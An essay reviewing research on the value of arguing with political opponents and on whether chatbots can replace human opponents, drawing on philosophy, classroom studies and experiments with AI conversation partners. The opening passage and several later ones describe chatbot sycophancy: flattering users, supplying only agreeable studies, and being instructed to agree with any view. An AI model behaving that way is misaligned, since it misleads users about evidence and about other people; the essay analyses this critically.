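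Current evidence suggests that competition gives companies a reason to keep chatbots agreeable, since an openly independent one risks lower ratings. The evidence that competition rewards ever more flattery is much weaker, and the GPT-4o update shows that too much flattery can hurt a company. None of these studies observed people switching between commercial chatbots over months, the behavior that would matter most to a company's revenue.

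User complaints also work better against some kinds of sycophancy than others. People noticed when GPT-4o praised them too much. A chatbot that gives a supporter of gun licences only the studies that support them is less likely to draw complaints, since users seldom recognise agreement as bias. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised, might not correct this, because a user who never notices the missing studies has no reason to become dissatisfied.

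## What do people gain from arguing with those who disagree?

People who argue with someone on the other side hear reasons they would otherwise miss, and they can become less certain that they are right. Whether they also come to like the other side better seems to depend on what they talk about. But people whose friends and relatives disagree with them tend to take less part in politics.

A neighbour who opposes gun licences will readily bring up the studies that an agreeable source leaves out. A library could also supply those studies, so access to facts is not enough to justify arguing with people.

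### Why an opponent and not a book?

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of hearing the other side in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true or partly true, and that even people who are already right need opposition. Without it, he thought, most people hold a true opinion as a prejudice, with little understanding of the reasons for it, and in time even its meaning fades.

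Mill thought people had to hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them", because believers do their utmost for their case, and not just from their own teachers, who attach a refutation to each. Sincerity seems to have mattered to him mainly because it produces the strongest version of an argument. Where an important truth had no opponents left, he recommended imagining some and giving them the best arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could devise. He conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, and thought the person who benefits is the calmer bystander.

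Later philosophers asked what the winners of a vote owe the losers. A gun licensing law, for example, also binds the gun owners who opposed it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that such a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where only the better argument counts. He insists that the discussion actually take place, because someone reasoning alone has to rely on their own picture of other people's interests, which only those people can correct.

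Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), base the duty on reciprocity. Citizens owe one another reasons that others who also want fair terms of cooperation could accept. "My scripture forbids guns" fails this test if the listener doesn't share the scripture, while "licences would save lives" passes even if the listener thinks it false. Gutmann and Thompson add that each side should look for the version of its policy that the other side finds least objectionable. A supporter of licences might propose that an application succeed automatically if officials don't decide within 30 days, which answers the complaint about delay and gives up very little.

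No experiment can show that citizens owe each other reasons. Researchers can test whether people reason better when they have to give them.

### Reasoning alone and in company

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people reason better when they argue with others. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they propose that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and assess what others say. They therefore expect people to be lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments for their own view, and much more demanding when they judge someone else's. A person who thinks alone has nobody to challenge their one-sided arguments.

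In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students who worked alone solved a well-known card puzzle, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could.

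Groups would do better than individuals even if discussion only helped them find the member who already knew the answer. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle, the chance that at least one of five people does so is

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38,

and for six people it is about 0.43. The groups did far better than that, so some of them must have worked out the answer by talking.

Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested the other half of the theory in 2016. People solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later, the researchers showed them one of their own explanations as if it came from another participant. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

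Having to answer to someone also changes how people think, though not always for the better. In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When people know the audience's views, they tend to shift their own toward them.

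These effects come from experiments, so we can be fairly confident that they are causal. But unlike the card puzzle, a dispute over values has no right answer, so an opponent can expose bad reasons without settling the question.

### Like-minded and mixed groups

Discussion helps much less when everyone in the group agrees. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since the late 1990s that like-minded groups tend to move toward a more extreme version of what their members already thought. In 2005, he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They gave their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the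 Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike.

One benefit of arguing with people who disagree is hearing more of the arguments for their side. Suppose four supporters of gun licences each know two arguments in favour that the others haven't heard, and all four know the same argument against. Each starts with two arguments in favour and one against. Once they have shared everything, each has eight in favour and one against, although nobody has said anything false or pressured the others. If two of the four were instead opponents, each with two new arguments against and both knowing the same one in favour, the group would have five arguments on each side, provided no other arguments overlapped.

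The Colorado study included no mixed groups, so it can't show how much of the shift came from like-mindedness and how much from discussion of any kind. The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, shows what can happen in mixed groups. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together. Participants then alternate between small moderated groups and sessions in which they question experts from competing sides. They don't have to reach a consensus, and at the end they answer the survey again.

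In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy at an event called America in One Room. A comparison group of 844 people answered the same survey questions without attending. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before they could apply to stay fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for government savings bonds for newborn children fell from 62% to 21%. Each party's supporters also rated the other's about 13 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer.

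These changes are very large. The weekend as a whole probably caused most of them, although people who agree to spend four days discussing politics may be unusually open to persuasion. It is harder to say how much came from arguing with opponents, because participants also read the materials, heard the experts and ate meals with strangers.

### Disagreement in everyday life

Few people attend a deliberative poll, so most political talk between people who disagree happens among friends, relatives and colleagues. In *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*, Diana Mutz (2025) compares two nearly identical surveys of Americans that she ran shortly before the 1996 and 2020 presidential elections.

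Political talk became more common over that time. In 1996, respondents named an average of 1.66 people with whom they discussed politics, and 24% could name nobody. By 2020, the average was 2.01 and only 13% named nobody. The 2020 average was 2.20 among people interviewed by telephone, the method used in the earlier survey. But almost all the additional partners were like-minded. The number of partners who disagreed with the respondent barely changed, while the number of neutral ones fell.

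Mutz concluded from the 1996 survey that two democratic virtues conflict. People who talk with opponents tend to be more tolerant and more aware of why others think as they do, while people who talk with allies are more likely to vote, campaign and participate in other ways. In 2002, in *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation*, she suggested two reasons why disagreement might keep people out of politics. It might make them ambivalent, and it might make taking a side socially risky because they have to face people who would object. Being answerable to others can therefore improve people's thinking but also discourage them from speaking up.

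If this theory is right, more like-minded talk should raise participation and lower tolerance. Mutz found that participation was significantly higher in 2020 than in 1996, and tolerance was lower. People also knew fewer reasons for other people's views relative to the reasons they knew for their own.

The evidence is correlational. Tolerant people may keep more friends who disagree with them, and two surveys can't separate the effect of conversation from other changes in American politics between 1996 and 2020, such as the rise in hostility between the parties. But Americans talked to about as many opponents as before, so if conversation explains the fall in tolerance, the cause must be the extra agreement and not a loss of disagreement.

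### Does talking to opponents make people like them?

In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans they had never met for video calls of about 12 minutes, which avoided the problem of people choosing whom they talk to. In the first experiment, all 478 participants described their perfect day. About half, chosen at random, learned just before the call that their partner supported the other party. They rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer than the others did (*d* = 0.34), but the difference had disappeared three months later.

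A second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics: what people liked about their own party and what they disliked about the other one. Discussing a perfect day again made people warmer (*d* = 0.41), but neither political topic had a significant effect on warmth. People who discussed their own party's strengths felt much less listened to than the comparison group (*d* = −0.67).

Because participants were randomly assigned, these effects are causal, but they don't show that political argument is useless. Participants explained why they belonged to opposing parties rather than arguing about a policy. Democrats and Republicans often agree on particular issues, as Santoro and Broockman point out, so a conversation about guns might have revealed some common ground. The groups were also small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. The pairs who discussed the other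 party's flaws became more convinced that people should talk across party lines (*d* = 0.37), even though they felt no warmer toward the other side.

Other experiments are more encouraging about political topics. In the research for Levendusky and Stecula's *We Need to Talk* (2021), mixed groups of Democrats and Republicans read and discussed an article about how much the parties' supporters have in common. Afterward they were less hostile than groups that had a non-political discussion, and the effect lasted at least a week. The article itself may have caused part of this effect. Rossiter and Carlson conclude from such experiments that cross-party conversation can reduce affective polarization across a range of topics and settings. Discussing politics therefore doesn't seem to be the obstacle, though spending the whole conversation on what divides the two people may be.

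Researchers also disagree about how long the warmth lasts. *Talking across the Aisle*, by Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi, compared cross-party video conversations with same-party ones. *Bridging the divide*, from the European university alliance CIVICA, reports that the reduction in affective polarization lasted at least three months. Participants had expected to feel uncomfortable with someone from the other party, but they enjoyed these conversations as much as same-party ones. They learned slightly less from them, as they had expected. The two experiments used different comparison groups, which might explain some of the disagreement about duration.

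Even if the warmth lasted, it wouldn't necessarily make people better citizens. In their first experiment, Santoro and Broockman found no improvement on any of nine outcomes related to democracy, such as whether people would refuse to vote for their own party's candidate if that candidate had violated democratic norms. They suggest that people keep their feelings about voters separate from their feelings about politicians.

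Conversation might also reduce hostility by correcting mistakes about who opponents are. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found in 2018 that Americans thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2% did, and that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were. In an experiment, giving people the correct figures made them see the other party's supporters as less extreme. Meeting a Republican on a modest income could help correct the first mistake, though one person is a tiny sample. Kalla and Broockman argue in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* that even activists who set out to persuade voters can become less hostile, because the job requires them to listen to voters' perspectives.

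### What students learn from arguing

Schools are one of the few places where people practise disagreement under supervision. In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy draw on a study that followed about 1,000 students in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. They argue that teachers should have students discuss questions on which reasonable people still disagree, and should treat questions with a settled answer differently. Students whose classes held frequent, well-prepared discussions were more interested in politics and in hearing from people who disagreed with them.

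Research on open classroom climates supports the same conclusion. Researchers usually measure openness by asking students whether they feel free to disagree with their teacher and classmates about politics. David Campbell found in 2008 that American students who reported a more open climate knew more about civics and were more comfortable with political conflict. *Probing issues relevant to students boosts civic engagement* (Danelski, 2026) describes a large survey of high school students in Chicago. Those who investigated and discussed issues in their communities were more likely to consider other people's points of view and were more interested in voting.

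None of these studies assigned students to their classes at random. A teacher who runs good discussions may be better in other ways, and a student who already likes politics may notice the discussions more. The Chicago survey also measured discussion in general, which may not involve much disagreement.

Newer studies examine particular discussion formats. In Structured Academic Controversy, which David and Roger Johnson designed, four students divide into two pairs and read reasons for and against a policy, such as compulsory voting. Each pair presents the best case for its assigned side while the other takes notes. The pairs then switch sides and must find new reasons for the position they just opposed. *Discussing Politics in Polarized Times* (McAvoy, McAvoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a 50-minute session in which students give their own opinions only in the last 10 minutes, when they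 also look for terms all four can accept.

The latest results on this format come from North Carolina State University's *Discussing politics can help students become more open-minded* (30 November 2026). 184 middle school and 360 high school students took part in these discussions and also did a control activity, in which they read about a topic on their own and wrote down their opinion. They were less certain of their views after the discussions and more certain after the control activity.

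This is stronger evidence than a survey because each student did both activities, so differences between students can't explain the result. The result could still come from differences between the topics, or from the order of the activities if it was the same for everyone. The contrast with reading alone suggests that reading the information isn't enough to make students less sure of themselves.

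Becoming less certain is a gain only for people who were too certain to begin with. *Evaluation Results*, published by Street Law, the non-profit that supplies the teaching materials, gives some reason to think that students weren't just confused. In an outside evaluation with 432 students, 69% said the discussions helped them form confident opinions, compared with 50% for the control activity. A student can be less sure that a view is right but more confident of having thought it through. Students on both sides also moved somewhat towards the other side's views. Conservative-leaning students became less opposed to legalising drugs, and liberal-leaning students became more willing to have courts treat young offenders as adults. But students' own reports are weak evidence of skill, and Street Law has an interest in good results.

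Debate seems to affect students differently from deliberation. NC State's *Political Discussions Focused on Consensus More Comfortable, Less Divisive for Students* covers 165 high school students at Close Up, a week-long civics programme in Washington, in 2019. Students' views moved closer together in small-group deliberations, where they tried to agree on a policy, and further apart in team debates, where they tried to beat the other side before a panel of their peers. Ninety percent felt respected in the deliberations and 76% in the debates.

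Paula McAvoy's explanation is that debaters spend most of their time with people on their own side, working out why the other team is wrong. This resembles Sunstein's account of like-minded groups. The topics may also have contributed. In McAvoy and colleagues' examples, students deliberated about a ban on assault weapons but debated the right to carry a concealed gun, and before-and-after surveys can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the topic.

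Debaters also had to stand up and speak for 30 seconds each, which many found frightening. The education researcher Walter Parker calls this productive anxiety, a mild discomfort that gets people to take part. One student said that she had been terrified, but that preparing with her team had built her confidence. *Productive Discussion across Political Differences* (McAvoy, McAvoy and colleagues, 2025) found that negative feelings about debate often reflected this kind of discomfort. However, in the 2019 study, young women were more likely than young men to hear something offensive and to hesitate before speaking, whichever format they used.

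Practice can also make disagreement less frightening. *Students Learn to Put the 'Civil' in Civil Discourse* (Gewertz, 2018) reports that class discussions made a high school senior near Denver feel more comfortable with disagreement, by her own account. She had come to see that people on all sides want what they think is best for everyone. This is one student's impression, but a thermometer rating of the other party might well miss such a benefit.

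The best evidence on reasoning skill comes from competitive debate. *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going* examines an after-school programme in Boston schools, many of whose students come from poor families. Debating raised English scores by 0.13 standard deviations, or about two thirds of a year's normal progress in ninth grade. The gains were mostly in analysis rather than rote skills. The researchers compared students with themselves at other times. This removes fixed differences between students who join a debate team and those who don't, but it can't rule out that students join just when they are becoming more serious about school.

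Different debate formats may explain why debate improved students' thinking in Boston but divided students in Washington. The Boston students competed in policy debate, in which teams normally have to argue both sides of the question over a season. The Washington students formed like-minded teams and argued one side. Having to make the opponent's case could matter more than whether anyone declares a winner, though no study described here tested that directly.

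### Six separate benefits

A substitute for a human opponent, such as a book, a classmate playing a role or a chatbot, might provide only some of the following benefits.

- Information. An opponent brings reasons and evidence that people haven't come across or wouldn't look for. A good book can do this too, provided they read it.
- Practice in giving reasons. People have to produce the arguments themselves, and someone has to look hard for the weak points. The Boston study is the best evidence that such practice improves thinking, although it wasn't a randomized experiment.
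- Correcting false pictures of opponents. This works only if the opponent resembles the people on the other side. Experiments show that accurate information about them can reduce prejudice, and that pleasant contact can make people warmer, at least for a while.
- Handling discomfort. People learn to stay in a conversation that they would rather leave, which requires some real awkwardness or risk of embarrassment. The evidence consists mostly of students' own accounts.
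- Being answerable to someone. An audience that can judge an argument, and whose opinion the speaker can't predict, makes people think more carefully. The effect on thinking is causal, but in everyday life the same pressure may discourage people from taking part in politics.
- Reaching terms. Two sides look for an arrangement that both can accept, so each needs interests of its own and the power to refuse. Students' views did converge when they had to agree on a policy, but the studies can't show how much of this came from the search for agreement.

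## Can a chatbot stand in for a human opponent?

A chatbot can replace a human opponent as a source of opposing arguments, and a few minutes with one can make people warmer toward the other party. But most of that increase in warmth disappears within a week or a month. There is little evidence that a chatbot can provide the benefits that depend on facing another person or reaching a deal with them.

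### A human, a chatbot and a page of text

Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to a human or an AI partner and measuring their attitudes afterwards. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) did this with 838 Americans, on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants. One group chatted with GPT-4o, another with a live participant who held the opposing view, and a third read a list of arguments. The chatbot and the human persuaders could draw on the same list, and their goal was to move people toward the middle of a seven-point scale. The human persuaders earned a $1 bonus if their partner's opinion changed.

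All three methods moved people roughly 10 percentage points closer to the midpoint, with no significant differences between them. So the arguments seem to have mattered more than who presented them. People enjoyed the chatbot more and felt it addressed their concerns better. Only the chatbot made them see their opponents' morals as more like their own.

The 10-point figure is probably somewhat too high. Walter left out people who started at the midpoint (4 on the scale), so someone who wavers between 4 and 5 would enter the experiment only after answering 5, and could then only stay at 5 or drop to 4. The experiment had no control group that saw no arguments, so we can't tell how much of the shift comes from such wavering. But wavering should affect all three groups equally, so the comparison between them still holds.

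The bigger limitation is that the human persuaders weren't the sincere opponents Mill had in mind. They disagreed with their partners about immigration but had instructions to argue for the middle and keep that goal secret. A fuller test would pair people with either a human who rejects their view or a chatbot that argues the same case, tell them which one they are talking to, and question them again weeks later.

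### Avoiding the other side

Many people avoid arguing with the other side. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,960 Democrats and Republicans, the first of which measured this avoidance. It gave 608 people repeated choices between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and writing about their own death. The researchers varied the writing time to find the length at which each participant found the two equally unpleasant. Participants then had to carry out their last choice.

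About half of the participants had a live human partner, and the rest had a chatbot that represented a typical member of the other party. On average, participants would accept 9.65 minutes of contemplating death to avoid the human but only 5.06 to avoid the chatbot (*d* = 0.34).

Most people saw the two partners as more alike than these averages suggest. The medians were 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so the typical participant found three minutes with either partner about as unpleasant as three minutes thinking about death. The gap in the averages comes mainly from a minority who would put up with a great deal to avoid a human opponent. AI opponents may therefore be most useful for people who would otherwise refuse to talk.

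Some participants talked to a real person from the other party, and none of those conversations contained insults or profanity. This is some reason to think the fear of such conversations is exaggerated, although the people who dreaded them most had presumably chosen the writing task instead.

An AI opponent would be more valuable if it made people more willing to talk to human ones. In the fourth study, 1,069 people spent five minutes with a chatbot, either learning how the other party thinks about immigration or debating whether cats or dogs are better. They then chose between talking to a real member of the other party and writing about death, each for three minutes. Of those who had discussed immigration, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had debated cats and dogs. The difference is statistically significant, but the data are compatible with an effect of anywhere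 from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The study measured only this choice, so it can't show whether the human conversations went any better.

### How accurately do chatbots portray the other side?

A chatbot that misrepresents the other party could leave people with a worse picture of that party. To check for this, Lira Luttges and colleagues asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans six questions about environmental concern, such as whether they would accept inconvenience to act in a greener way. Participants answered for themselves and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. They then talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o, which played such a person, and guessed again. The researchers also asked the chatbot the same six questions as a typical Democrat and as a typical Republican.

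| Environmental concern (1–5 scale) | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Real average | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Average guess by the other party | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| Chatbot playing a party member | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Average individual error before the chat | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| Average individual error after the chat | 1.05 | 0.54 |

The chatbot exaggerated both parties' positions by about 0.6 standard deviations, but Democrats' picture of Republicans was so far off that even an exaggerated Republican could correct it. The chatbot could also help many Republicans, even though their average guess was closer to the truth than the chatbot was. Their errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out in that average. Individual Republicans were wrong by 0.70 points on average, compared with 0.43 for the chatbot.

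By the same logic, a chatbot that exaggerates could mislead people who already know the other side well. This study also had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from guessing twice. It covered only one subject, and a chatbot may describe the parties less accurately on guns or abortion.

Participants also rated the other party 4.3 points warmer on the feeling thermometer after the conversation (*d* = 0.37). Among Democrats, those whose guesses improved most tended to warm most, while among Republicans the two changes were unrelated.

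The third study added the missing control groups. Among 679 Democrats, those who talked to an AI Republican rated Republicans at 29 degrees on average. Those who debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders rated them at 17 (*d* = 0.58 and 0.59). When the researchers had a language model rate the conversations, the AI opponents differed from the cats-and-dogs chatbot mainly in contradicting stereotypes of the party they represented. They differed less in friendliness, and in this study the cats-and-dogs chatbot was rated more empathic.

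For the fourth and fifth studies, the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions, telling it to be warm, acknowledge what was reasonable in the user's view and admit where its own side gets things wrong. Such an opponent is unusually pleasant, so these two studies don't show what effect an accurate portrayal of a typical partisan would have.

### Opponents who agree and allies who don't

A political opponent usually belongs to the rival party and holds a contrary opinion. The experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* varied party and opinion separately. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans picked an issue that mattered to them, wrote down their position and discussed it with GPT-4.1 in up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with their position.

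The table compares three of the groups with the fourth, in which a chatbot from the participants' own party agreed with them. Affective polarization is in thermometer points, and satisfaction is on a five-point scale.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization, right after | Affective polarization, at least four weeks later | Satisfaction with the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −1.2 (not significant) | −0.28 |
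| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.80 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −1.7 (not significant) | −0.71 |

The researchers had predicted that conversations would help most when they broke the expected link between party and opinion, and the opponent who agreed with participants did have the largest effect. Participants' own positions on the issue didn't change in any group.

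Both chatbots narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties, but in different ways. The agreeing chatbot from the other party made people 4.3 points warmer toward that party. The disagreeing chatbot from their own party mainly made them 2.3 points cooler toward their own party, which isn't what most people hope for from political conversation.

Only the chatbot that belonged to the other party and disagreed with participants resembles an ordinary opponent, and its effect is the least certain. The effect disappeared when the researchers included only participants who had correctly recognised the chatbot's position. They suspect that part of the effect arose because the chatbot was instructed to stay civil.

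The agreeing opponent has a different problem, because the researchers had told the chatbot to agree with whatever the participant wrote. A Democrat who wants compulsory gun licences and one who wants to ban handguns would both have met a Republican who shared their view. After talking to the chatbot, people placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own view on a 100-point scale, but the experiment didn't test whether this new picture of the party was more accurate. If it wasn't, the chatbot reduced hostility by giving people a false picture of their opponents, which would be another form of sycophancy.

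### How long do the effects last?

Warm feelings toward the other party fade quickly. In the fifth study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, 1,104 Democrats talked to a chatbot for five minutes. Right after the conversation, those who had talked to an AI Republican rated Republicans 9.8 points higher than those who had debated about cats and dogs. A week later the difference was 1.0 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

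When the researchers combined this follow-up with one from their third study, they found a small remaining effect (*d* = 0.12). It was larger among the more extreme half of participants (*d* = 0.26), the people it is most important to reach. However, they hadn't planned this combined analysis, and the planned test for a difference between more and less extreme people was not significant.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, the effects on affective polarization had disappeared by the follow-up survey, which 82% of participants answered. But people who had met a disagreeing member of their own party still saw themselves as 3.9 points further from that party on the issue.

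Opinion changes seem to last longer. In Walter's first experiment, 811 people discussed US support for Ukraine with a chatbot. One version argued for keeping support at its current level, which was the midpoint of the scale. It reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points relative to a control chatbot, and the effect was still statistically significant 29 days later in a survey disguised as an unrelated study.

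The control chatbot, however, had instructions to make people feel validated and leave them more confident in their opinion. The 20-point difference is therefore between an AI opponent and a fairly sycophantic chatbot, and some of it may come from the sycophancy.

Still, the result fits with the loss of confidence, lasting up to 21 days, reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*. One possible reason is that people can remember an argument about Ukraine, whereas the usual news and conversation soon influence their feelings about the other party again. Human opponents don't clearly do better, since experiments have had mixed results on whether the warmth from cross-party conversations lasts. A chatbot is available every day, but these studies don't show whether repeated conversations would build lasting warmth.

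### Do people dig in?

An opponent can also make people defensive. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* that some people hardened their views when a chatbot argued against their values. They had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with a chatbot that argued for more, argued for less or stayed neutral. On an eight-point scale, average support for spending rose by 0.18 with the chatbot that argued for more, fell by 0.44 with the one that argued for less and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one.

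According to the researchers, a third of conservatives resisted the case for cuts and more than half of liberals resisted the case for increases. They call this a backfire effect, meaning that the attempt at persuasion pushed people the other way. The figures give little support for that:

- Of the 35 conservatives who heard the case for cuts, 12 ended up wanting more spending. But so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot, a difference of three people.
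- Of the 62 liberals who heard the case for increases, about 52% didn't change their answer and 37% moved toward the chatbot's view. Only 11% moved away from it, compared with 13% who lowered their preference after talking to the neutral chatbot.

Someone who keeps the same opinion has resisted persuasion but hasn't become more extreme. The study also compared liberals with conservatives, rather than people with moderate views and people with extreme ones, so it doesn't show that people with extreme views are especially likely to resist persuasion.

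*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, tests that better. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, they picked the issue on which each person held the most extreme view, from a list that included gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. GPT-4o-mini argued against that view, while a control group chatted about firefighters. One version of the chatbot was blunt, and another acknowledged the participant's points and asked questions. Both made people's views less extreme than the control group's, by almost the same amount (*d* = 0.28 and 0.27).

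*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a study of only 83 people. After talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that reinforced their view. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Current evidence therefore gives little reason to fear that AI opponents routinely harden people's views.

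### Making the case yourself

People can hear an opponent's arguments without answering them. In most of the studies by Lira Luttges and colleagues, participants had to find out what the other party thinks, which is closer to an interview than an argument. In the ten-minute conversations about the environment, participants wrote about 200 words each.

People seem to put in more effort when a chatbot disagrees with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, participants wrote longer messages to a chatbot from the other party that disagreed with them than to one from their own party that agreed (by 0.53 standard deviations), and their messages responded more closely to what the chatbot had written (by 0.52). Both are automatic measures of language, so they don't show whether the arguments were good.

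Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, gave 469 Americans a more demanding task. Participants imagined a party where they met an outspoken acquaintance, played by GPT-5.1. The chatbot opened with a provocative remark about an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling, and the participant had to argue against it. Some participants defended their own view. Others got a chatbot that took their side, so they had to argue for the position they rejected. The chatbot tried to win a debate in some conversations and looked for common ground in others. Another 58 people wrote an essay for one side without a chatbot.

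Overall, the AI conversations did not improve feelings toward opponents significantly more than the essays did. This result is weak because the 58 essay writers, split between two sides, were too few to detect a modest difference.

The side participants argued made more of a difference. The researchers measured how much better participants thought of people who shared their view than of people who didn't. This gap shrank more among those who defended their own view than among those who argued against it (*d* = 0.21). Those who defended their own view also moved further toward the other side on the issue itself (*d* = 0.20).

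The researchers had predicted the opposite, since classroom studies suggest that students become more open-minded when they argue for a side they reject. The result probably arose because the chatbot always takes the side opposite the one the user argues. A supporter of gun licences who defends them hears the case against them, but a supporter who has to attack them hears a fluent argument for what they already believe, much like hearing one-sided facts from a sycophantic chatbot.

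The essay results fit this explanation. People who wrote an essay for the side they rejected reported understanding that side better than did people who argued for it against a chatbot (*d* = 0.53). Among people who defended their own view, those who argued with the chatbot reported more understanding than those who wrote an essay (*d* = 0.74). When people had to argue against their own view, those with a cooperative chatbot also reported more positive feelings toward opponents than those with a debating one (*d* = 0.26).

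Two weeks later, 350 people came back to discuss a new issue. Among those who had defended their own view, the improvement in feelings had disappeared, although the new topic makes the two sessions hard to compare. Those who had argued against their own view now scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about seeing things from other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments people make themselves take longer to have an effect. This idea is interesting but tentative, because the analysis was exploratory and the comparison group had shrunk to 10 essay writers.

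People who defended their own view against the chatbot became less supportive of democratic norms compared with essay writers (*d* = 0.35). But 44% of answers already had the highest possible score before the conversations, so the measure could show a decline more easily than an improvement.

A chatbot may not have to argue to be useful. *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in which a chatbot asked people questions to get them to spell out the arguments for their views. On gun regulation based on mental health, this moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing did. The experiments are better evidence that talking to a chatbot can add something to writing alone than the 58 essays are, because they had many more participants. They also suggest that some of the benefit of arguing comes from having to explain a view, regardless of who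 is asking.

### Less discomfort, and nobody to answer to

A chatbot makes disagreement easier partly by making it less awkward, but people may need to experience some awkwardness to get used to it. Some discomfort remains even with a chatbot. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, people were much less satisfied with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them than with one from the other party that agreed. They seem to have minded the disagreement more than the party label.

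Participants who talked to a chatbot from the other party were also less willing to discuss politics with the group it represented. But the comparison group rated conversations with their own party, so the result may only mean that people prefer talking to their own side, rather than that AI opponents make them less willing to talk to real ones.

How the chatbot disagrees also matters. Hruschka and Appel found that the blunt and accommodating chatbots moderated opinions equally, but the accommodating one left people warmer on the thermometer toward those who disagreed with them (*d* = 0.55). The accommodating chatbot differed less from the chat about firefighters (*d* = 0.23), which suggests that bluntness itself made people colder.

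People were far more willing to talk to the accommodating chatbot again than to the blunt one (*d* = 1.35). They were also somewhat more willing to talk to a human who disagreed with them (*d* = 0.29). The researchers measured willingness only right after the conversation, and some of the difference may be because the blunt chatbot put people off.

People adopted some of the accommodating chatbot's manner while talking to it. They hedged and acknowledged its points more than people who talked to the blunt chatbot (*d* = 0.61). But the groups didn't differ when the researchers later asked them to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic. A chatbot that acknowledges every point may also be poor preparation for arguing with an angry relative, though the experiment didn't test this.

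Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that AI opponents work because nobody is there to judge the participant. They contrast their results with Santoro and Broockman's, in which talking about party politics with a human stranger did not make people feel warmer toward the other side. But the tasks were too different for this comparison to settle the matter. The human pairs discussed the parties themselves, while the chatbot users were trying to learn what the other side thinks about one policy.

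If the explanation is right, people who don't feel judged by a chatbot also lose the pressure to think self-critically that Lerner and Tetlock described. A chatbot may give well-informed replies, but people have little reason to worry about being judged by it. A teacher could restore some of that pressure by reading the transcripts, but this would also bring back the fear of being judged.

Having nobody to answer to could be an advantage outside the conversation. Mutz thinks social risk helps keep people with politically mixed friends out of politics, and an AI opponent could supply opposing reasons without that risk. This is a guess, though, since a chatbot could still discourage people from taking part in politics by making them ambivalent.

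### Reaching terms with something that has no stake

A chatbot differs most from a human opponent in negotiation. Suppose a supporter of gun licences offers a chatbot playing a gun owner a compromise: automatic approval after 30 days. The chatbot may accept, but the rule would not affect it, and no real gun owner has agreed to anything. Its answer is at best a prediction of what gun owners would say, and such predictions can be far from accurate, as the questions about the environment showed. A chatbot inclined to agree might also accept terms that gun owners would reject, which would make compromise look easier than it is.

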